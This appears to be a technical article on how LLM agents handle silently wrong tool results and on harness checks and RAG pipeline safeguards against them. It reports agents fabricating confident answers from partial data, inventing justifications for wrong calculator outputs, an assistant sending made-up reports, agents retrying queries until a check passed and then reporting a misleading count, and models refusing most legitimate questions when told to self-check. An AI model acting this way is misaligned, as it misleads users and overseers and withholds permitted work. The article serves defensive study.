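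The model GLM-5.2 took the long reading time as strong evidence of an interest in pets. It then requested summaries of videos the user had watched, which covered comedy, daily life and public speaking. None concerned pets or finance, and the model treated the lack of finance videos as support for its guess. It then called another tool for keywords, which returned "cat litter" and "canned cat food". Its final answer recommended pet content, although the request had mentioned an interest in news about the battery maker CATL.

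The keyword tool worked correctly, because cat litter is a sensible keyword for a cat owner. Someone checking only that step would have found nothing wrong. If a system acted on the answer automatically, the user would see streams about cats.

### A broken calculator

Research on this problem began with simple arithmetic. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024) gave five language models 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with answers from a broken calculator. When the correct answer was 25, for example, the calculator might return 21, −25 or 205. The models tended to copy the wrong answer and invent a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47 percent lower than their best results without a calculator.

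Warning the models that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker ones most. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46 to 81 percent and Gemini 1.5's from 93 to 95 percent. In a separate test where the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer, the larger ones caught most mistakes, even in problems they could not solve.

The models rejected wrong answers more often when more characters had changed, and the size of the error mattered less. If newer models behave similarly, they may miss an offset that turns 500 into 1500, because it adds only one character.

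Arithmetic is a favourable test because a model can work out the answer itself, which it can't do for a patient's creatinine or a warehouse's stock. Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the output of two tools that guide a simulated household robot. The best F1 scores were between 0.60 and 0.69.

### Errors with and without a message

In real use, an agent has to notice a bad result while working on something else. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this in 1,920 runs of 24 tasks in areas such as simulated file systems, share trading and travel booking. The six models were ordinary and reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen3 model. The reasoning versions work through a problem at length before answering.

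Most runs included one fault. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced an error message. The fourth kind of fault corrupted a result but kept its format, for example by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. Another language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What happened | Agent treated the result as a problem |
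|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% |
| No fault | 26.8% |

The faults that come with an error message call for quite different responses, yet agents noticed them almost equally often. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of a result.

The 58.8 percent figure probably overstates how often agents noticed the corruption, because they also reported problems in 26.8 percent of the runs without a fault. If they reported unrelated problems equally often in the corrupted runs, they noticed only about 44 percent of the corrupted values, calculated as (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8).

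Runs with a corrupted value left the simulated files and accounts in the same final state as a fault-free run 60.4 percent of the time, only slightly less often than two fault-free runs matched each other (63.3 percent). But an agent can leave every file correct and still give its user a wrong number.

Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. They noticed corrupted values about as often as they had without this instruction (59.6 percent, compared with 60.6). The warning in the calculator experiment may have worked better because those models had only one result to judge and were not also trying to finish a longer task.

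### Half the success rate

RITE tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and gives all of them the same error at the same point. Zhang and colleagues recorded nine shopping workflows and chose 167 points from them. At each point, a model received the history so far with a correct value, an error message or a plausible wrong value, and then continued on its own. The table gives the range across ten models.

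| Value in the history | Task success | Model noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72–83% | Not applicable |
| Error message | 51–56% | 47–59% |
| Silently wrong | 28–40% | 21–34% |

Models noticed fewer errors here than in Kraishan's test, partly because Zhang and colleagues defined noticing more strictly. A model had to point out the anomaly and also act on it, such as by calling the tool again.

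Calling the tool again would have returned the correct value. Among the runs in which a model noticed the error, 66 percent succeeded when the model called the tool again, compared with 39 percent when it did not. Some models recovered the correct value but did not keep using it. One model had to find the last comment in the opening part of a live stream. It retrieved the correct time window, but later replaced it with a ten-minute window of its own and picked the wrong comment.

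Wrong categories were harder to notice than wrong numbers. Models noticed 34 percent of numbers moved into a neighbouring range, but only 10 percent of categories that had become too broad or too narrow. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks odd only to a reader who considers the rest of the user's history.

The success rates may be too low. A language model judged the answers, and in a sample of 100 it accepted 69, while a majority of human reviewers accepted 89. Comparisons between rows are more reliable because the same model judged them all.

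### Confident answers from incomplete data

An agent that can't get the data it needs should say so. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measures how often agents state a wrong answer as fact instead. The researchers ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault in 2,100 runs. The agents gave a correct answer in 19 to 68 percent of these runs, depending on the model, and a fabricated one in 6 to 26 percent.

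Those rates mostly come from faults that produce an error message, such as a locked database. When a tool returned part of the data as if it were complete, agents fabricated an answer in 38 percent of runs. In one case a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The real rate for partial data is probably above 38 percent, because in some of these runs the fault had nothing to remove and the agent received complete data.

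The researchers altered the same tool call in three ways to separate the effect of the fault from that of the content. Agents fabricated answers in 35 percent of runs with partial data, 20 percent with an empty result and 16 percent with a message that the data was unavailable. An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication overall but did not help with partial data. An agent that adds up half a table without detecting that the rest is missing has no indication that it is inventing a value.

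This also limits what a check on the final answer can catch. Kaynar and colleagues added a second model and code that compared the agent's figures with the tool results. Fabrication fell from 17 to 11 percent overall, but only from 38 to 32 percent with partial data, because the agent's $32,000 matches the sum of the rows it received.

### Does reasoning help?

In Kraishan's study, reasoning models detected problems less often than the ordinary versions, by 9.3 percentage points on average. The reasoning models changed course more often after a fault but recovered about equally often. Kaynar and colleagues seem to find the opposite. When they stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent, and it rose for every agent.

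The results are compatible, because Kraishan compared separately trained models while Kaynar and colleagues compared each agent with itself. Kraishan also judged agents only by what they wrote, so a model that noticed an error but didn't mention it was counted as missing it. The difference was clear only for the Qwen pair. It therefore seems sensible to let an agent reason, but not to assume that the reasoning version of a model will catch more bad data.

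### Faults in real scientific tools

The experiments so far used faults that researchers had made up. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) looked for existing faults in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. Each request passes through a wrapper, a small program that translates between the agent and the database's API. The researchers used a language model to find possible faults in documentation and code, then checked 198 test cases on 15 databases by hand. They confirmed 91 failures, including 52 in the APIs and 25 in the wrappers.

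Missing data was the most common problem. AMPSphere is a database of peptides that may kill microbes. Its website shows the predicted probability that each peptide does, but its API leaves this probability out. The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, dropped a field that shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification.

One failure concerned scale. A tool called ChIP-Atlas returns scores based on a logarithm:

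score = −10 · log₁₀(Q)

Q measures how likely a finding is to be false. A score of 50 means a Q of 0.00001, which is strong evidence for the finding. The agent took the score for a general measure of confidence, and on a scale from 0 to 100, 50 would look like even odds.

The researchers built each test around a suspected fault, so, as they note, the 91 failures do not mean that 46 percent of calls to such tools go wrong. Most of the failures were lasting gaps between a database and its API or wrapper, not recent changes. Still, the audit shows that silent failures occur in working services. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) also shows this, having measured them in 15 real APIs.

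### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments isolates a change of unit. The broken calculator added and removed digits, but an error such as 205 in place of 25 does not match a unit conversion. Kraishan changed numbers by at most 60 percent, whereas switching from kilograms to pounds raises them by 120 percent. Kaynar and colleagues rescaled numbers in some web responses, but their results combine these cases with truncated data.

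Few studies change what a tool's results mean while an agent is using it. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) changes tools' descriptions, parameter names and the list of available tools, but deliberately keeps what each tool does the same. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) mentions other benchmarks that add, rename and retire tools. These benchmarks test whether an agent can still make the right tool call, not whether it understands a result whose meaning has changed.

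The closest test is in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026). In it, a distance calculator keeps its name but gets a new description, which states that the tool always returns the distance between Beijing and Shanghai. In the published error examples, trained agents called the tool anyway. These agents had a description of the change, which they would not have if upstream data changed silently.

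Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of RITE because an agent would have no evidence that a value was old. *AgentCheck* (2026) gives agents some evidence. When asked for India's current population, three of five agents gave the 2011 census figure, even though the tool result included the year. All five did worst on the category of faults that covers stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data.

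A direct test would be easy to build. An agent could look up the weights of 20 parcels and book a van to carry them. After the tenth parcel, the lookup service would switch from kilograms to pounds without changing the field name. Researchers could compare the agent's bookings with those from a run without the switch. They could also make the switch before the first parcel, to see whether agents rely on earlier results to notice it.

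Such a test would probably be harder than RITE in one respect. In RITE, an agent can get the correct value by calling the tool again. But after a supplier changes a unit, every new call returns the new unit, so an agent that repeats the call would get the same wrong number and might trust it more.

### Real incidents

There appears to be no well-documented incident from 2025 or 2026 in which an agent took a harmful action because a supplier had silently changed its data. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the nearest published record. It describes 22 incidents in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner messages.

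In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page where the assistant kept material for its daily summary. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the assistant sent it out as a routine digest. In other incidents, the assistant reported software releases that did not exist and gave made-up instructions for repairing the computer it ran on.

These failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 automatic tests, but a person reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70 percent of the failures. That is worrying for agents whose output goes straight to another program without anyone reading it.

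Wu's record is limited to one system over eight weeks, and Wu, who runs the system, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Many of the causes lay in the system's own code and configuration, not with an outside supplier.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) turned Wu's categories into eight kinds of fault and injected them into 80 test tasks for two DeepSeek models. The agents still completed about two-thirds of the tasks. Where the researchers could trace the corrupted value, it spread to later steps in roughly one run in five, and about two-thirds of those runs still passed the test. A company that counts completed tasks would record those passing runs as successes, which may be one reason so few incidents of this kind are public.

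## Checking tool results before an agent uses them

Agents accept many wrong results when nothing else checks them, so the checking has to happen in the harness, the ordinary code that runs an agent's tool calls and can test each result before passing it to the model. Some of the checks for feature tables also work for tool results almost unchanged, while others need a log of many calls or a few extra calls.

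### Output schemas

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for describing tools, calling them and returning results. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP software kits.

A tool's developer can publish an output schema, which states the fields and types of the tool's results. The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification makes the schema optional but requires a server that publishes one to return results that fit it. The client, the program on the agent's side, "should" check the results against the schema, so a client that skips the check still complies with the specification.

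A schema may not catch a change of units. In the specification's example, a weather tool returns a temperature, which the schema defines as a number. The unit appears only in the description, "Temperature in celsius". If the supplier switches to Fahrenheit, 22.5 becomes 72.5, which is still a number, so the result passes validation.

Developers can write stricter schemas. The July release allows any keyword of the JSON Schema language, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), so the weather tool could have limits and a fixed unit:

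```json
"temperature": { "type": "number", "minimum": -60, "maximum": 60 },
"unit": { "const": "celsius" }
```

If the schema also requires both fields, a supplier that switches to Fahrenheit and labels the new unit correctly will fail the check immediately. If the number changes but the unit label doesn't, the limits catch a reading of 72.5 but miss any temperature below about 15.6 degrees Celsius, which is under 60 in Fahrenheit. As in a data contract, limits work well for catching a change by a large factor, such as the one for creatinine, but not a switch from kilograms to pounds.

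A more basic obstacle is that many tools return no structured data. *Structured Content vs Content* examined the code of 22 popular open-source MCP servers. Only three sent structured results. Eighteen sent plain text, and ten of these had turned the data into prose, markdown or a similar format. The developers of the remaining server had written output schemas, but a library removed them before they reached the client. The survey picked servers to show different approaches, so these shares are not estimates for all servers. If the text contains JSON, as it did for eight servers, a harness can parse it and apply its own schema. If the server writes "Acme Corp, 1200 staff" instead, the harness first needs a program to extract the number, and a change of wording can break that program.

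MCP does little to alert clients when the meaning of a tool's data changes. A server can notify clients when its list of tools changes, but a laboratory that switches units still offers the same tools, so clients receive no notification.

### Schemas for requests

A schema can also prevent silent failures by rejecting a bad request before the service misreads it. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues sent altered requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. Excluding requests that the services understood anyway, all 111 that broke a machine-readable rule got an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule written only as a sentence in the documentation failed silently. However, most rules are missing from schemas. Of 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions, 7.5 percent had a list of permitted values and 15.2 percent had any rule that a program could check.

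One people-search service described its "department" filter with a single example, "executive". The service accepted at least 17 other terms, but not "engineering" or "finance", which returned zero people and no error. Twelve models never chose an accepted term in 88 attempts. When the researchers put the accepted terms into the schema, none of 89 attempts failed. Listing the terms would also help if the supplier renamed a department and updated the schema, because agents would see the new term and a validator would reject requests that still used the old one. All four researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services, though their audit of public descriptions did not depend on that platform.

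An agent's request to a tool can be valid and still be the wrong one. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a model the same rules for its tools either as prose or as schemas, then had it diagnose software faults.

| Average per run | Prose | Schemas |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 |
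| Total | 6.86 | 6.75 |

The total hardly changed. The schemas seem to have turned malformed calls into well-formed but useless ones, and the model solved no task under either condition. This pilot used only eight tasks and one very small model of half a billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would misuse a valid call. It does show why a team should not measure progress by counting schema errors.

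### Versioned contracts

A version clause can catch a change that leaves the values looking normal. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) applies this idea to agents. An operator approves a tool together with the file that describes its API, and the software stores a fingerprint of that file, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character. Before each call, ten checks compare the request with the approved contract. These include checks of the version, the tool's name, the caller's permissions, the input schema and whether the call may delete data.

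Gupta tested the software on 45 invented cases. It caught all 35 unsafe requests, blocking 29, holding three for human review and letting three through with a warning. It allowed all ten safe requests. A schema check alone caught eight of the unsafe requests. The cases tested the same discrepancies that the checks look for, so the perfect score shows that the software works as designed, not that it would catch every real fault. Gupta tested the fingerprint separately from these cases. The software compares fingerprints only when it starts, so it misses later edits until somebody restarts it.

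Gupta leaves open the most important case here, where a service's behaviour changes but its description stays the same. The fingerprint covers the description, and all ten checks apply to the request. If the laboratory's service begins to return micromoles and nobody edits the description file, every check passes. A version check on the result would be more useful. The harness could require the analyser's software version with each creatinine value and hold back values from untested versions. This again depends on the supplier sending the version.

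Contracts can also cover an agent's own stored instructions. Many agents keep "skills", written procedures that name web addresses, software versions and settings. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only the details a procedure depends on and ignores those it merely mentions. Checking every detail raised false alarms in 40 percent of cases without a harmful change. The selective method raised none in 599 such cases and, with the best model, found 76 percent of the known changes. It may miss changes in a service's behaviour, because it mostly compares names, versions and addresses.

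### Drift tests need a log

A drift test compares two samples, but an agent that looks up one parcel's weight has only one value. If the service returns 22, the parcel may weigh 22 kilograms, or it may weigh 10 kilograms and the service may have switched to pounds. No statistical method can distinguish these cases using only that number.

A log can let the team compare new results with old ones. The harness stores the tool, the request, the time and each field of the result, and the team pools the records of all its agents. Suppose about two-thirds of parcels weigh between 1.5 and 11 kilograms, with a median of 4. If the tool switches to pounds, the median becomes 8.8. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test against 1,000 old results would have roughly an even chance of detecting the change after 20 new results, and would usually detect it after 50. An agent that books a van for 20 parcels would have finished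 by then. But if a company's agents together look up 50 parcels a minute, it could stop the other agents within a minute or two.

The mix of requests changes from week to week, though, so the logged weights can rise while the service is working properly, for example when a furniture shop becomes a customer. Comparing repeated lookups of the same parcel is more reliable. The weight should be the same from one day to the next, so a ratio of 2.2 is strong evidence of a switch from kilograms to pounds after only a few repeats. The harness can also request a parcel that staff have weighed themselves on a regular schedule, much as a laboratory tests a control sample. This works for quantities that stay fixed, but not for a stock price or a patient's latest creatinine.

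### Silent failures in 15 research services

A harness can detect some faults without a log by sending the same service a few related queries. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, researchers at Virginia Tech and the biotechnology company Genentech present SilentGuard, a harness that does this.

The researchers first measured the problem in 15 public services for research data. They sent each one a search without a filter, the same search with a correct filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten services ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, or 691 times as many. Three services ignored a correctly named filter if its value contained a typing error. The researchers could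 test 14 services with an oversized request, and six of these returned fewer records than requested without an error. Eleven of the 15 services failed silently in at least one of these ways.

The mistakes were in the requests, but an upstream change can cause the same ones. If a service renames a filter and ignores the old name, every agent using the old documentation starts getting unfiltered counts.

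### The count check

SilentGuard relies on invariants, relations that must hold between correct results. Suppose 120 records in a catalogue meet condition A, and an agent wants to know how many of them also meet condition B. Every record that meets A either meets B or does not, so the two groups must add up:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

The harness sends the second and third queries itself. It checks only whether the three counts agree, so it doesn't require the right answer. The table shows invented counts for a service with different faults.

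| Fault | A and B | A and not B | Sum | A alone | Does the equation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 75 | 120 | 120 | Yes |
| The service ignores B | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | No |
| It never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | No |
| It adds 1 to every count | 46 | 76 | 122 | 121 | No |
| It counts every record twice | 90 | 150 | 240 | 240 | Yes |

The last row shows the main kind of error the check misses. If the service multiplies every result by the same factor c, the equation becomes c × 45 + c × 75 = c × 120, which is true for any c. A repeated upload that doubles every record therefore passes the check.

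A change of unit can also go undetected if a team only checks that the parts add up to the total. If a warehouse holds 450 kilograms of fragile goods and 750 kilograms of other goods, the total is 1,200. In pounds, the figures are about 990 and 1,650, with a total of 2,640, so they still add up. Adding a constant to every figure breaks the equation because the constant appears twice on one side and once on the other, but multiplying every figure by the same factor doesn't, because the factor cancels out. To catch a change of scale, the harness needs at least one value from outside the service, such as the weight of a parcel that staff weighed themselves.

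The check can miss other faults too. If a search for "lung" also returns "lung-left", and the opposite search leaves out both, the counts add up but are still wrong. The check can also raise false alarms. If ten of the 120 records have no entry for B, a service may put them in neither group, so the two counts add up to only 110. In a busy database, the total may also change between the first query and the third.

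The harness tests each condition in turn, so a query with two conditions needs four extra queries and one with three needs six. SilentGuard also has checks that need fewer queries. It rejects a request if a filter name is missing from the service's published list. It can change a filter's value and check whether the count changes, which caught 26 of the 28 wrong filter names that the services had ignored. For a list of records, it checks that each record meets the filter and that none appears twice.

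These checks suit searches much better than simple lookups. The researchers read the documentation of 13 services and classified 84 operations. All 43 operations that search or list records allowed some exact check beyond the list of permitted names, but only five of the 16 that fetch a single item by its identifier did. Retrieving a patient's creatinine or a parcel's weight is a lookup by identifier.

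### Warning the agent or withholding the value

When a check fails, the harness can warn the agent or withhold the value. The SilentGuard researchers compared these responses on 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 invented records, such as how many samples passed quality control and came from tumours. They introduced six kinds of silent fault into the catalogue service and tested seven open-weight models, meaning models with published parameters.

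| What the harness did | Wrong answers | Correct answers | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Check and warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Warning, and permission to say "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Failed value withheld | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

The warning alone barely helped, although the agents had apparently read it. In runs with an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40 percent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Giving the agents permission to abstain helped a lot, but between 0 and 59 percent of answers were still wrong, depending on the model. When the harness withheld the value, no model gave more than 4 percent wrong answers.

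The researchers also had a second language model judge each count, and they blocked the counts it distrusted. This left 70.8 percent of answers wrong when the judge did not see the results of the extra queries, about as many as with no check, but only 6.1 percent when it did. The judge had no basis for rejecting a single well-formed count, just as a drift test cannot detect a change from a single result.

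The harness has to remove a number that fails the check, as well as reject it as an answer. In a version that left the number visible but accepted only counts that had passed the check, one model was still wrong in 24.8 percent of runs. Agents kept trying other queries until one passed, then reported that query's count, which answered a different question.

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers by abstaining and does not recover the right ones. Under a fault, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. Much of this loss probably comes from one of the six faults, in which the service ignores the word "not". The agent's own count is then usually right, but the check's query for "A and not B" fails, so the harness withholds a correct number. On tasks without a fault, 84.9 percent of answers were correct both with and without withholding. During a fault, withholding removes 72.3 wrong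 answers per 100 runs, but also 14 correct ones. It is therefore worthwhile unless the benefit of a correct answer is more than about five times the harm of a wrong one.

The researchers also tried automatic repair, in which the harness recounts by another route and passes on the new number. On the six original faults, this gave 57.3 percent correct answers and 3.0 percent wrong ones. They then wrote six new faults and ran the harness without a model on 216 tasks. Repair released 102 wrong counts, including 49 repaired numbers that it had marked as verified. SilentGuard released 53, all from faults that the count check cannot detect. Its wrong-answer rate was 24.5 percent, compared with 61.1 percent with no check. The 24.5 percent figure is a better guide to how SilentGuard would handle unfamiliar faults than the 1.7 percent.

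More capable models did not solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models Sol, Terra and Luna gave wrong answers in 70.2 percent of faulted runs without a check and in 0.5 percent with SilentGuard. The warning alone reduced Sol's wrong answers from 89.4 to 11.3 percent, but Terra and Luna were still wrong in more than half of the runs. When the researchers told the three models to run the count check themselves, the models gave few wrong answers, but their accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1 to 20.4 percent, apparently because they refused most questions. Genentech's policy prevents the release of the logs from these runs.

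In tests on nine real services, the researchers gave the open-weight models documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8 to 21.3 percent and raised correct ones from 3.5 to 69.5 percent. Here the agents recovered because the harness rejected the wrong name before the call and, for some services, listed the valid names. This simple check alone did as well (21.0 percent wrong) as the full SilentGuard system, so a team should probably install it first.

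Checking a filter's name does not catch an error in its value. The nature-observation service iNaturalist, for example, silently ignores dates in the wrong format. When the documentation gave the wrong format, every answer was still wrong after the name check. Changing the filter's value to see whether the count changed reduced wrong answers to 20.0 percent, mostly because the agents then gave no count.

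Sending every request twice and using the second answer helps when a fault clears by itself, but not when the change is lasting. It can also cause harm. In one benchmark, it led to an average of 2.36 duplicate bookings, payments or messages per run.

### Rules learned from clean results

Many tools have no exact invariant, so Panthi and Abdelfattah infer rules from the tools' past results, much as other software infers a schema from past data. Their software, Outcome Monitors, looks for fields that are always present, numbers that are always positive, a small set of recurring categories, dates that always come in the same order, and results that repeat part of the request, such as a customer number. It keeps a rule only if the rule held in every past result and there were enough results to test it.

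The software could catch some unit changes by learning rules for pairs of numbers with a fixed linear relation. Suppose a parcel service returns the weight and the postage, and postage has always been 2 + 0.5 × weight. A parcel of 10 kilograms costs 7. If the service starts returning the weight in pounds but the postage stays the same, the result contains 22 and 7, while the rule predicts a postage of 13. A new tariff would also break the rule, so an alarm shows that something changed but not that the weight is wrong. If the service returns only the weight, the learned rules have no second number to compare it with, and both 10 and 22 satisfy a rule that weights must be positive.

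When a result breaks a rule, the harness passes it to the agent with a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could use. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this on 80 difficult workflows with injected faults. Adding the notes raised the completion rate across four models from 10.9 percent to 28.1 percent. The list of tools seems to account for the gain. Notes without the list did no better than no notes, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points.

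This looks inconsistent with the SilentGuard experiment, in which warnings barely helped. The results probably differ because the agent in the workflows could turn to substitute tools for the missing value, whereas the catalogue gave the same wrong count every time. The learned rules also rarely detected a wrong count. When the SilentGuard researchers tried them on the catalogue, the rules flagged 3.5 percent of faulted runs and 6.2 percent of fault-free ones.

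Learned rules do worse on realistic faults. Panthi and Abdelfattah based one set of faults on the incidents in Wu's personal assistant, and the rules caught about 46 percent of those faults. In one group of runs, the rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. The notes did not help agents complete more tasks on this set, where agents finished most tasks without them.

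The rules can also screen recorded tool responses without running an agent. They flagged 0.80 percent of 53,078 responses from 427 public tools, including error pages that the tools had returned as successes. Nobody checked every flag, so the share that were real faults is unknown.

### A procedure for a team with an agent

The procedure below combines these results. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

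1. List the agent's tools and note what it can do with each result. A wrong weight in a summary is a nuisance, while a wrong weight in a van booking costs money and a wrong creatinine value can affect a drug dose.
2. Reject any request with a filter name or value that the service does not list, and return the permitted ones to the agent.
3. Require a schema for every result that leads to an action. It should include limits, the unit as a separate field and, where the supplier provides one, a version number. If the tool returns only text, write a small program that extracts the values and fails if it cannot find them.
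4. Add an exact check where the tool allows one. For counts and totals, use the count check on the numbers that reach an answer or an action, since it multiplies the number of queries.
5. Send known cases on a schedule, at least one for each unit that matters. Log all results by field, and run drift tests on the pooled log.
6. Tell the agent that it may answer "cannot be determined", and make sure that the program receiving its answers accepts this.

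The response to a failed check should depend on how certain the check is and on whether the agent has another source.

| What happened | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| The request uses an unknown filter name or value | Blocks the call and returns the permitted ones |
| The result breaks the schema or an exact invariant | Repeats a read-only call once, then withholds the value |
| The unit or version is new | Withholds the value until somebody has approved it |
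| A known case gives a wrong result | Suspends the tool for all agents and alerts the team |
| The result breaks a learned rule | Passes it on with a warning and a list of other tools |
| A drift test on the log raises an alarm | Alerts the team, which sends a known case |

A person should make the decision if the agent is about to take an irreversible action based on a value that no exact check covers, or if the harness has withheld a value the task needs. The person needs a second source, such as the original laboratory report or a scale, because looking at the same number again would add no information.

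Sending every warning to a person would soon become impractical. If a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and learned rules flag 0.80 percent of them, staff receive 80 warnings, which take nearly seven hours to review at five minutes each. If only one flagged result in 20 leads to a payment, a booking or a medical decision, staff can review just those four carefully before the agent continues.

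## Checking retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents, such as handbooks, contracts or web pages, and gives the language model the best matches along with the user's question. The documents are upstream of the model, and so is every program that handles them before they reach the prompt.

### From a document to the prompt

In a hypothetical hospital, an agent answers nurses' questions from a drug handbook. A parser converts the handbook from PDF to plain text, and another program cuts the text into passages of about 2,000 characters. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. An index stores each list with its passage. When a nurse asks about digoxin, a heart drug, the embedding model turns the question into a list too, and the search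 finds the passages with the most similar lists. The harness gives these passages to the language model, which writes the answer.

One table in the handbook is headed "Daily dose in micrograms" and has a row with "digoxin" and "250". An edit at any step can change what the model reads about digoxin.

| Step | Silent edit | What the model may then read |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | The pharmacy issues a revised handbook, and the old one stays in the collection | Two different doses |
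| Parsing | A new parser drops table headings | "digoxin 250", with no unit |
| Cutting | An engineer shortens the passages to 800 characters | The row without the heading above it |
| Embedding | A new model embeds the questions, but the index keeps the old lists | Passages about something else |
| Indexing | The nightly refresh stops | Last year's dose |
| Search | An engineer reduces the number of results from ten to three | The dose, without the warning for kidney patients |
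| Prompt | A new template leaves out the passages' dates | Two doses, with no sign of which is newer |

The prompt still contains readable text in every case, so no program raises an error.

### Two embedding models with lists of equal length

A search usually compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (magnitude of a × magnitude of b)

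Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what happens when an engineer changes the model for the questions only. In this invented example, every list has a magnitude of 1. The old model turns the nurse's question into (1, 0), and the new model turns it into (0, 1).

| Passage | List in the index, from the old model | Similarity to the old model's question | Similarity to the new model's question |
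|---|---|---|---|
| Digoxin doses | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Storing digoxin | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Visitor parking | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 |

After the change, the search ranks visitor parking first. The new model is as good as the old one. If the hospital rebuilt the index with it, the three passages would become (0.28, 0.96), (0.60, 0.80) and (0.96, 0.28), and the ranking would be correct again. With real models, a mismatch would probably scramble the ranking rather than reverse it.

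Google's guide *Embeddings* says that `gemini-embedding-001` and `gemini-embedding-2` produce incompatible embeddings, so users who upgrade need to embed all their existing data again. Both models return 3,072 numbers by default, so a database that checks only the length of an embedding will accept output from either one.

An index built with OpenAI's older ada-002 model will accept lists from its newer text-embedding-3-small, because both models return 1,536 numbers, but the similarities between the two models' lists are not meaningful. An answer in *Mixing embedding services?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, warns against comparing them because each model learns its own way of representing text. Vercel's *text-embedding-3-small*, a page from a company that resells access to models, wrongly describes the newer model as a direct replacement and says that existing indexes "work without rebuilding"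 because the lists are the same length.

Smaller differences can also do harm. Google recommends that users of the newer model put a short description of the task before each text, and do so consistently for documents and questions. The newer model also silently cuts off PDF input beyond 8,192 tokens, so the end of a long document may be missing from the index.

Rebuilding a large index is expensive, so some teams keep the old one and translate new questions into the old model's lists of numbers. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) cites a method that finds 95 to 99 percent as many of the right passages as a full rebuild would. But according to the paper's subtitle, reusing the old index postpones the rebuild and "never avoids" it.

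### Lost headings and misread figures

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, measured how much parsing errors affect answers. Their test, OHRBench, has 8,561 document pages and 8,498 questions. Answers scored 36.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones when the text was perfect, and 31.1, or 14 percent lower, when it came from the best parser. Severe recognition errors cut the performance of most search methods and language models by nearly half.

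Edit distance, which engineers often use to judge parsers, is a poor guide to the harm parsing errors cause. It measures how many characters differ from the correct text. In OHRBench, the parser MinerU had a lower edit distance than another parser, Marker, but searches found more of the evidence in Marker's text. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (2026) compared two kinds of damage that affected about the same small area of a page. Erasing text reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 63.5 to 63.1 percent, while damaging the page's structure reduced it to 56.2 percent.

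Parsers have improved, but such measures still have the same weakness. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a page for which one parser invented a table of percentages. An older measure gave this output 98.6 out of 100, the same score as a correct output. The paper's own measure, which penalises errors by severity, gave the faulty output 58.7 and the correct one 100. The best parser scored 90.1 across 4,317 pages, but that parser was made by LlamaIndex, the company that built the test.

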